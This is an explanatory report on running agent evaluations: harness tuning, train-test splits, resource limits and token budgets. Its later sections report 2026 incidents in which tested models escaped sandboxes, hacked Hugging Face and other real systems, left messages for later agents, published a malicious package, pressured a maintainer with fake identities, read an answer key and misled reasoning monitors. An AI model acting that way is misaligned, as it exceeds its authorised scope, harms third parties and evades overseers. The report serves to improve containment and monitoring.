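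A product floor has other drawbacks. The developer decides when the product changes, so a rise in scores between two reports may come from an update to Codex rather than from a new model. The developer could also tune the product for popular tests. Because each developer has its own product, running every model in its maker's software compares whole systems. HAL raises the concern that this link between model and harness will put independent harness builders at a disadvantage. Evaluators with little money may also treat the floor as the whole test.

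The rule is still worth following if the evaluator also tests the model in at least one harness other than the product and reports all the scores with version numbers. Similar scores are some evidence that the harnesses weren't limiting the model. If the scores differ by 36 points, the lower one is clearly a poor measure of what the model can do.

### Tuning the harness, step by step

Even a good harness usually needs some work to suit a new model. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. UK AISI's checklist for researchers includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing egregious failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and reporting changes that didn't help so that colleagues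 don't repeat them.

Under METR's guidelines, the evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which means getting the model to follow instructions, use the tools in the right format and make a reasonable attempt at the goal. METR recommends at least basic fine-tuning (further training) to achieve this. At a minimum, the harness should let the model reason in writing, run commands on a command line and see the results, and handle tasks that exceed its context window.

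The evaluator then runs the agent on development tasks, reads the failures and sorts them by how easy they are to fix.

| Type of failure | METR's examples | During development | On the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off the instructions; the agent waits for approval that nobody will give | Fix them all | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
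| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith attempt to fix them | Leave them as failures |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Tune the harness, or decide to treat them as spurious | Leave them as failures after tuning; otherwise correct them as spurious |

A spurious failure is weak evidence of the model's underlying ability, and the same small fix works on almost any task. METR suggests checking whether an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistake recurs in the same direction. If an agent always underestimates the difficulty of tasks, for example, a line in the prompt might correct it. If it sometimes overestimates the difficulty and sometimes underestimates it, METR would call that a real failure of judgement.

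Tradeoffs are harder because the fix for one task may damage another. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tuned web search in its Claude app. The model had to search when asked about the weather but answer from memory when asked who founded Apple. Pushing it to search more would have helped with the first question but hurt the second. Finding a balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

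Suppose a team has 30 development tasks and 60 test tasks for the refund agent. On its first run, the agent completes nine of the development tasks and fails 21. In eight of the failures, it asks a manager for permission, although the test has no manager. In three, the harness has cut the returns policy in half. These 11 failures are spurious, so the team rewrites the prompt and repairs the harness. In another six, the agent rechecks the order until it runs out of turns. These failures involve a tradeoff, and the team tells the agent how many turns remain. In the last four, the agent misunderstands the rule on partial returns. The team adds worked examples, which fix one case, and accepts the other three as real failures.

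METR advises the team to repeat this loop until it has dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, the team can stop after addressing the five biggest causes.

The team then runs the test tasks, and the agent passes 33 of 60. Four of the 27 failures came from a crash in the simulated payment system. The team repairs the system and reruns those four tasks, and three pass. Five other runs ended because the agent ran out of turns. The team had already tuned for that problem, so those runs stay as failures. The final score is 36 of 60, or 60%, up from 55%. A clear report would give both figures and explain each change.

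The right label for a failure can depend on what the evaluation is meant to show. If it is testing whether the model *can* process refunds, the habit of asking an absent manager for permission hides the model's ability. If the shop is testing its finished product, customers will experience that habit, so METR's corrections would make the product look better than it is. In some shops, asking a manager would be the correct behaviour.

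METR's method deliberately leans towards higher scores because it is meant to catch dangerous abilities. An evaluator can correct spurious failures fairly freely, but needs stronger grounds to discard a success. The evaluator can alter and rerun a task that looks too easy only if it has a clear bug or a new human trial shows that it has become significantly easier. Without these limits, a developer that wanted a low score could dismiss its model's successes as flukes. METR also treats a significant drop in the score after exclusions or reruns as evidence of gaming.

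The procedure takes a lot of work, though METR estimates in *Resources* that an experienced small team could complete it within a month. METR also warns that wrong labels can make the result too high or too low. It had not run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Some of the labels have probably become outdated since 2024 as well. METR classed difficulty in condensing a long task into the context window as a real failure. Developers now build compaction into their products, so if a run fails because the harness lacks it, an evaluator should try adding it before blaming the model.

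### Why the test tasks must stay separate

Tuning on the tasks that produce the final score inflates that score in two ways. The more obvious is that the developer adds hints about those tasks to the harness. Suppose the agent fails a task because the order number has an unusual prefix, and the developer adds "order numbers may begin with KX" to the prompt. The agent will now pass that task, but the hint is useless for orders with any other prefix. After 30 such additions, the prompt contains many of the answers to the test.

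The other way is selection, which inflates the score even if nobody reads the tasks. Suppose 20 versions of a harness each give the agent a 40% chance on every task, and the evaluator runs each version once on the same 50 tasks. By chance, the best of the 20 will score about 53% on average. An evaluator who publishes that result overstates the agent's performance by about 13 points, because the same version would average 40% on new tasks. The inflation is smaller if some tasks are nearly always easy and others nearly always impossible, because chance then has less influence, but it doesn't disappear.

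The Network calls tuning on the same data used for the reported results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap. The exploratory set, with two to five tasks, is for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves. The tuning set, with 70–80% of the tasks, is for adjusting the prompts and settings. The evaluation set, with the remaining 20–30%, is for the final score, and the evaluator shouldn't look at it while tuning. The Network also wants evaluators to record every setting they try, including those they discard, so that readers can tell if the published harness was, for example, the best of 20.

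These percentages can leave too few tasks for the final score. If a suite has 100 tasks, the evaluator might use five for exploration, 70 for tuning and 25 for the score. With 25 tasks, a score of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 60%, which is too wide to support most claims that a model is below a danger threshold. The Network says in a footnote that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more. METR's division is the reverse, with a small set of practice tasks and a much larger test set. This will often be better for long agent tasks, which are expensive to build and run.

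The split also has to keep each family of similar tasks within one set. If a suite contains six refund tasks that differ only in the product, a random split will put some in each set, and the harness will be tuned on tasks nearly identical to the ones used to test it.

METR's corrections can conflict with the Network's rule, because the evaluator reads the test runs and changes some results. The two are compatible if the evaluator freezes the harness before the test and afterwards makes only repairs that would apply to any task. The evaluator could then restart a crashed payment system but could not add the KX prefix to the prompt, however small the change.

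METR treats a much higher score on development tasks than on test tasks as a warning sign of overfitting, particularly if the agent also fails differently on the two sets of tasks. It suggests checking whether a less heavily tuned version of the agent does better on the test tasks. HAL had prepared for a similar problem with CORE-Bench by holding back a second set of papers to use once an agent passed 80%, and Claude Code's result triggered that plan.

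### When to stop tuning

Evaluators can always try another prompt, so they need a way to decide when the tuning is good enough. METR's procedure ends with the evaluators declaring that they don't know of any easy way to improve performance dramatically, and don't think another team is likely to improve significantly on their test score.

In a footnote, METR limits this declaration to saying that no known approach would *predictably* bring a large improvement. No evaluator could rule out that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week. The declaration therefore depends on what people in the field know at the time. A harness without compaction could have met this standard in early 2024, but would struggle to meet it for long tasks now.

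CORE-Bench shows how hard it is for evaluators to answer this question about their own work. Within about a week of HAL publishing its 42% score, Carlini had raised it to 78% with a product anyone could buy. HAL could not have predicted such a large gain with confidence, and says the result surprised it. But trying the developer's own harness was an obvious step, and much cheaper than HAL's original run. An evaluator who signs METR's declaration should at least have tried the obvious alternatives. Otherwise, "we know of no easy improvement" can be true only because the evaluator didn't look for one.

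Evaluators can use some objective checks to see whether a harness is well tuned. METR expects an agent's success rate to be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and to fall towards zero on the hardest, so a low rate on easy tasks suggests that the harness still needs work. Evaluators can also run the procedure on a familiar model and see whether the score is reasonable. A harder test uses a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. Evaluators try to elicit its full ability without the password. If they fail, their methods might also miss abilities that other models have but don't display. METR describes this test as ideal rather than required.

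METR would also like another team to check the declaration afterwards by trying to beat the score. Few evaluators can pay for a second team before a model's release. Publishing the harness and the transcripts lets outsiders try later, as Carlini did, but by then the developer may already have acted on the lower score.

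## Setting up the environment and keeping the agent inside it

An agent installs software, runs programs and edits files, so its success depends partly on the machine it works on. Even with a well-tuned harness, the score can be misleading if the machine runs short of memory or contains files from an earlier trial. "Two agents with different resource budgets and time limits aren't taking the same test," according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026).

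The evaluator also has to stop the agent from affecting anything outside the environment. Several experienced organisations failed to do this in 2026, and the agents they were testing attacked real companies and people.

### A clean start for every trial

In its January guide, Anthropic recommends starting each trial from a clean environment. For the refund test, this means restoring the order database, payment records, ticket queue and outgoing mail from a saved copy, and deleting any notes the agent made.

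Without this reset, the second trial would begin with the kettle already refunded. A careful agent would notice this and decline to issue another refund. It would then pass if the grader checked only whether a refund exists, even though it did nothing, and fail if the grader looked for a call to the refund tool, even though it was right to decline.

Leftover files can also give the agent an unfair advantage. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude did better because it examined the previous trials' git history, a log of changes to the code.

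Trials that share a machine or a database may also fail together. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of refund trials. Over 100 independent trials, its score will usually fall between 50% and 70%. If all the trials use one database and it fills up halfway through, every later trial fails and the score drops to about 30%. The usual formula would then give a confidence interval of roughly 21% to 39%, which is far too low, because the formula assumes independent trials and the last 50 failures share a single cause. Sorting the failures by machine and start time is a quick way to spot this.

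Trials run on separate, new machines can still affect one another if the agents can all write to the same outside service, so an evaluator can't assume the trials are independent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents with separate tasks left messages for one another in a service for installing software. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where later agents found and used them.

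### How much memory and processing power to allow

Anthropic discovered the effect of memory limits when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was the way Anthropic enforced the benchmark's limits. Each task runs in a container, an isolated space with its own files and programs. The software that manages containers has one setting for the amount of memory it guarantees and another for the limit at which it kills the container. Terminal-Bench recommended one figure per task, and Anthropic used it for both settings. The software therefore killed any container that briefly exceeded the figure, even if the agent was about to succeed. The official leaderboard used a system that allowed short spikes.

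Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. It gives the clearest results for three of them:

| Limit on resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About +2 points, which could be chance (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

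Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The score rose less than the errors fell because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above three times, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four because the agent could now solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

A tight memory limit can distort a comparison by affecting which model looks better. In one Terminal-Bench task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under such a limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Others do the mathematics with Python's standard library and need little memory.

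The effect is smaller on tasks that need less memory. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software projects, Anthropic tried 227 problems ten times each. Giving the agents five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends setting a task's guaranteed memory separately from the limit at which it is killed. For example, a task might be guaranteed two gigabytes and killed if it exceeds six. The evaluator should choose the gap so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain, and report the ratio of the limit to the guarantee. Almost any gap will pass this test in a small pilot, because large differences can arise by chance when there are few trials. The evaluator should therefore also state how large a difference the pilot could have detected.

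Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with a lot of spare capacity, then chose limits that didn't affect the final results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, but the new limits may not explain all of the improvement. The maintainers also repaired some tasks and removed others that had become too easy.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups match. That threshold comes mainly from one benchmark and Anthropic's own models, and the company says it hasn't tested other developers' models rigorously. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model slows down when it is busy. Anthropic hasn't measured this effect, but suggests running public coding tests on several different days.

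Agents being compared need the same memory limit. But a tight limit is hard to justify when testing whether an agent could break into a server, because an attacker can easily rent more memory.

### Realism and reproducibility

Anthropic advises testing an agent in an environment that works much like the one it will really run in and adds no noise of its own, but these two aims often conflict. For example, if a test uses a real payment provider, scores vary from day to day because the provider sometimes fails to respond. A simulated provider that always responds gives steadier scores, but then the test can't show whether the agent pays twice after a timeout.

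The evaluator can often get some of both by simulating the fault. For example, the payment system could time out on the first refund call in ten chosen tasks every time anyone runs the test. But simulation covers only the faults that somebody thought of.

The same problem affects research agents. Anthropic notes that the right answer to a research question can change as web pages change. A saved copy of the pages keeps the answer fixed, but as the copy ages, the test becomes less like research on the live web.

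Security tests are the hardest case. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, a company that tests frontier models' hacking abilities for their developers, argues that real attackers use the internet, so a simulation without it can misjudge the danger. The argument is a strong one, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. But Irregular made it while explaining how its own tests had led models to attack real websites.

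### Whether to connect the environment to the internet

Some tests require internet access. BrowseComp, for example, tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the open web. Coding agents often need to download software, and UK AISI gave agents open internet access in its hacking tests so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. But an agent with internet access may find the answers to the test online, or do something that affects real people.

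An evaluator can give the agent full network access, partial access or none. The most cautious option is to install everything in advance and disconnect the environment. This suits the refund test, since the agent needs only a few known tools. It is harder with open-ended coding tasks, where an agent may fail only because the evaluator didn't foresee which package it would need.

Another arrangement lets the agent reach only a service that supplies software packages. OpenAI did this for some tasks it meant to keep offline, but the service had its own internet connection to fetch packages, and agents found ways to send requests to the outside world through it. An evaluator can prevent this by loading the packages in advance and then disconnecting the service from the internet. Making the service read-only would also stop agents from using it to leave messages.

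An allowlist permits connections only to named sites, but it is easy to make too broad. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a case in which Frontier Security, a US testing firm, blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable for package maintenance. Kimi, the model being tested, downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answer key.

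Open access is the most realistic choice and the hardest to control. An evaluator who grants it has to rely on instructions to the agent and on noticing problems quickly. It makes more sense to start with a disconnected environment and add only the connections the tasks need.

### What the guidance said before the incidents

*Containment* means keeping an agent's actions from affecting systems outside the test. In the refund test, it means using a fake payment system and intercepting all outgoing mail, so that no real customer receives a confirmation from the test.

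Anthropic's January guide doesn't cover containment. It recommends "isolated" trials, by which it means that each trial starts from a clean environment. It also lists speed, reproducibility and "no user impact" as advantages of automated tests. That last assumption is fair when a company tests a support agent on copies of its own data, but it turned out to be wrong for tests that ask a highly capable model to break into systems.

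OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises what evaluators should disclose under the company's May playbook: the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. These disclosures help readers judge whether they can trust a result. The list doesn't include containment, which concerns whether the test was safe to run.

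UK AISI's existing sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which the agent works, to the design of the test. UK AISI also isolated its agents from its internal systems, and none of them tried to break through that isolation. The harm they attempted was on the open internet, which UK AISI had deliberately let them access.

### The incidents of summer 2026

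In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to look for solutions to their test tasks. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face breach until about a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

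One warning came in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents' message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. When the software-package service broke down on 4 July, the leaders of the response didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

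California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left internet access open, although the prompts said Claude had none. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 systems installed it.

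In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also withdrew its original view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

OpenAI (2026) reported a similar problem on 4 August. One of its models had attacked a real website during Irregular's tests, because the test's fictional company had the same name as a real domain and the environment had internet access by mistake. Irregular attributes the disclosures several of its customers have made since 30 July to this one scenario. It doesn't think the incident reveals much about any particular model, since the site was easy to break into. Anthropic's revised view of its own incidents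 is less forgiving than Irregular's, although Anthropic also believes they wouldn't have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

UK AISI's case was different because it gave its agents internet access on purpose. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

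UK AISI found these events in about 8% of runs, far more often than Anthropic did. The three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed involved six of roughly 141,000 runs, or about one in 23,500. UK AISI used a single difficult exercise and gave every agent open access, so its higher rate doesn't mean it was more careless. At Anthropic's rate, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts has less than a 0.5% chance of seeing an incident.

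### The rules that followed

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices for every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. OpenAI announced changes to its own research on 26 August. It had already promised to review its approach to third-party testing, but doesn't appear to have published the outcome.

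| | Anthropic: practices for outside testers | OpenAI: changes to its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every prompt states the targets, permitted actions and network limits | Review promised for outside tests |
| Isolation | Hardened sandbox with no internet by default; a check before every evaluation | More isolated sandboxes; one breach shouldn't be enough to reach the internet |
| Credentials | The keys for using the model stay outside the environment | Review promised for outside tests |
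| Monitoring | Continuous checks on reasoning, actions and network activity | Monitors read the reasoning in all tool-using evaluations of models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level |
| Stop conditions | End the run if it leaves its scope | For the most severe alerts, pause unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Escalation | The monitor alerts a person | Clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart |

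UK AISI announced similar changes. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring.

Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody misconfigures the network. The same mistake would make "You do not have internet access" false, and give the agent a reason to think that whatever it reaches is part of the simulation. UK AISI's prompt listed several systems as out of bounds but didn't specify which uses of the internet were allowed.

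Clear instructions help with some models more than others. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. With Mythos 5, Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real, and the model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. These results show that an evaluator shouldn't rely on the prompt alone, but the two experiments changed different things, so they can't be used to measure exactly how much better one model would follow a plain instruction.

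Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking benchmark involved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going out of scope. UK AISI says this doesn't explain all the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed.

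Checking that a task has a solution won't remove the pressure on the agent. A test of the limits of a model's ability has to include tasks the model may be unable to solve, and an agent stuck on a solvable task can behave much like one stuck on an impossible task. Evaluators can at least state in the prompt that the agent may stop and report failure.

Fictional names need checking as well. Irregular had looked for real companies with the name it chose but missed one. It now recommends checking again before each run, because people keep registering new domains. A simpler precaution is to use a web address ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. This makes the environment somewhat less realistic, since a capable model will probably recognise the ending.

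**Isolation.** Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. A script that tried to open a public website from inside the sandbox would probably have caught the mistake before the tests began. The same check wouldn't have caught the flaws in OpenAI's setup, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents found unknown vulnerabilities.

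Anthropic recommends using the model itself to find flaws in the sandbox. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the attempt closely, the sandbox has no internet connection, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic wants testers to do this at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. If agents stumble on a flaw once in 5,000 ordinary runs, watching ten runs has only about a 0.2% chance of revealing it. A model deliberately looking for a way out should find it much sooner.

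**Credentials.** If the model's API key is stored inside the sandbox, an agent that escapes can take it. The evaluator can prevent this by having software outside the sandbox add the key to each request. But in both OpenAI's and Irregular's incidents, the agents used credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet. The evaluator can't remove those, so only network restrictions can keep agents away from them.

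### Watching the run and stopping it

UK AISI noticed the unsanctioned activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when a general security system flagged unusual data leaving the network. Staff stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. Monitoring the agents as they worked might have revealed the activity days earlier.

Hacking tests are hard to monitor because the agent has permission to do things that look malicious. Irregular reports that existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate attacks in its exercises. But the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into the run. Anthropic asks testers to give the monitor the scope of the exercise, because without it the monitor can't distinguish an attack on the practice server from an attack on somebody's website.

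A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, those that review a model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled them. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Evaluators should also have a simple rule that checks every network connection against a list of permitted addresses, regardless of the agent's reasons.

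OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the system works, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident. A better test would be an incident the monitors' designers hadn't seen.

Anthropic's practices require a run to end once the monitor finds that the run has left its scope, while OpenAI gives staff up to 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false and expects them to pause the activity if they can't. By contrast, the evaluation on 27 June continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Half an hour is still a long time for an agent that can run commands every few seconds, and OpenAI aims eventually to shut down severe cases automatically.

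Automatic stops also affect the score. If a monitor wrongly ends five runs out of 100 and the evaluator counts them as failures, the score could be up to five points too low. If the evaluator leaves out every stopped run, an agent that breaks the rules whenever it gets stuck will look better than it is. It makes sense to decide before the test how to score stopped runs, rerun those stopped by mistake, and report how many runs the monitor stopped.

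An alert only helps if it reaches somebody who understands it and can stop the run. OpenAI had information about the message board from late May, but the people leading the response in July didn't have it. The same problem can arise between organisations. UK AISI detected the activity in its tests on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. Irregular wants evaluators and developers to agree in advance how to share transcripts after an incident, which would avoid negotiating over confidential material during an emergency.

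### Finding the runs that a fault affected

An evaluator who discovers a misconfiguration needs to know which earlier runs it affected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of security tests, argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" for this purpose. The idea comes from software operations, where engineers record which version ran, its settings, and who approved it.

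Anthropic's experience supports the proposal. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, criticised it for taking roughly three months to discover an incident from April. Anthropic took even longer to find the January incident, which it discovered only in August. Its first search used an AI agent to look for transcripts with possible internet access, but missed a set of them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely, and found no other case as serious.

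The receipt has to include the result of an attempt to go online, made from inside the sandbox at the start of the run. A record of each run's intended settings wouldn't have helped, because it would have listed the environments as offline.

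## Setting budgets for time, tokens and money

Evaluators have to end each run at some point, and they usually count a run that hasn't succeeded by then as a failure. Some agents stopped at the limit are stuck, but others may be a few steps from the answer. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports, from joint work with Irregular, that since November 2025 frontier models have been able to make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than hacking tests typically allow.

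### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | How it can end a run that would have succeeded | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | An agent that runs one command per turn hits the limit; another puts the same commands in one script and finishes | Conversations, where each turn takes up a customer's time |
| Tokens | The agent reads a long log file and has too few tokens left to act on it | Long computer tasks |
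| Wall-clock time | A program takes 40 minutes to compile on a busy machine | Work with a real deadline |
| Attempts | The first answer contains a slip that the agent would have fixed on a second try | Tasks where a user could also check the answer and try again, such as code with tests |
| Inference cost (the charge for running the model) | An expensive model reaches the limit halfway through a sound plan | Claims about what somebody could afford |

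Many evaluations set several of these limits, and a run ends at whichever it reaches first.

A token limit is ambiguous unless the evaluator states which tokens count. In a simple harness, the model rereads the whole conversation on every round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long after 100 rounds, but the model has read about 10 million tokens in total. A 10-million-token budget could therefore allow about 100 rounds or 5,000, depending on whether rereading counts.

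"Attempts" can mean separate runs or repeated answers within one run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated answers on five benchmarks, letting six models submit up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the later answers added 25 points to the average score when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and nine points when it didn't. Part of the nine-point gain came from crediting a run if any of its answers was correct, even though a user with no way to check the answers wouldn't know which one to believe.

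The evaluator should also record why each run ended. In the same study, a run stopped early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended that way and 2% ran out of tokens, so a larger budget alone would have changed little. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 34% of runs ran out of tokens, and some of those might have succeeded with a larger budget.

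### METR's rule of twice the human cost

In its 2024 protocol, METR says the compute budget for a run should be at least twice the cost of the human labour needed to do the same work.

If a security engineer who earns $75 an hour needs eight hours to break into a practice server, the labour costs $600, and the agent's budget should be at least twice that, or $1,200. At an average of $2 per million tokens, that pays for 600 million tokens. A 15-minute task at the same wage needs only $37.50, or about 19 million tokens. METR tells evaluators to calculate the cost as if the software used simple efficiency measures, such as saving the model's work on text it has already read.

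METR's main argument for a multiple of two rather than 20 is that an agent costing more than twice as much as a person can't compete with people economically, which rules out some of the dangers the protocol addresses. METR accepts that a capable agent could still be worrying at a higher price. It also observed in 2024 that agents rarely made good use of much more compute, but this is no longer generally true. For tasks where a single success would be dangerous, such as building a biological weapon, METR suggested about ten times the usual budget, which the agent could divide between one long effort and several shorter ones.

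The rule has held up better than the evidence behind it because it gives longer tasks larger budgets. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares human working times with the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed to solve each task. As a rough guide, a task that takes a human one minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. Using the same token cap for every task therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the model looks unable to do them when it may only have run out of tokens.

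METR's rule also sets higher budgets than current practice. The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's cyber ranges, would take an expert about 20 hours, so at $75 an hour the rule gives a minimum budget of $3,000. UK AISI reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At similar prices, a 100-million-token run would cost under $120. METR does allow evaluators to stop a hard run early when the model is obviously unlikely to succeed.

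### What larger budgets reveal

UK AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges. OpenAI reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI therefore concludes that evaluators should describe such a score as performance under the harness and budget used, and as only a lower bound on what the model can do.

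On UK AISI's narrower hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or about five points for each. At that rate, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the five after that another 100 million. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

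The gains are smaller in some other fields. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones, averaging over six models. The last column divides each gain by the size of the increase, because some budgets rose much more than others:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (upper end), tokens | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
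|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on Terminal-Bench is misleading on its own because the budget rose by only 37% and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens didn't help. UK AISI suggests that agents benefit most when they can check their own work, for example by running code. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems.

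Scores also depend on how the token budget is divided among runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with the split budget. An evaluator who reports "10 million tokens per task" should therefore specify how many runs shared them.

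### Expected cost per success

A low success rate can still matter if runs are cheap. OpenAI therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of each success where evaluators can measure success over repeated attempts. If each run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of runs needed for one success is 1/p, and

expected cost per success = c/p.

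If an agent costs an average of $50 a run and succeeds 5% of the time, the expected cost per success is $50/0.05 = $1,000. The average cost per run must include failed runs, which often cost more than successful ones because they use the whole budget.

The $1,000 is an average, so after spending it on 20 runs there is still a 36% chance of having no success. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 59 runs, or $2,950.

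The cost per success also depends on the limit. In this invented example, the evaluator tries three limits on the same task:

| Spending limit per run | Average spent | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $19 | 1% | $1,900 |
| $60 | $50 | 5% | $1,000 |
| $200 | $160 | 8% | $2,000 |

With the lowest limit, most runs end before the agent can succeed. With the highest, the evaluator pays for many long runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. UK AISI found this pattern on its difficult tasks and recommends looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. That budget works well for estimating cost, but it can be too small for estimating what the model can do. In the example, the evaluator would report 5% when the agent can reach at least 8%.

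The formula fails when runs aren't independent, for instance because agents find notes from earlier runs. In a real attack, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders, who then fix the vulnerability.

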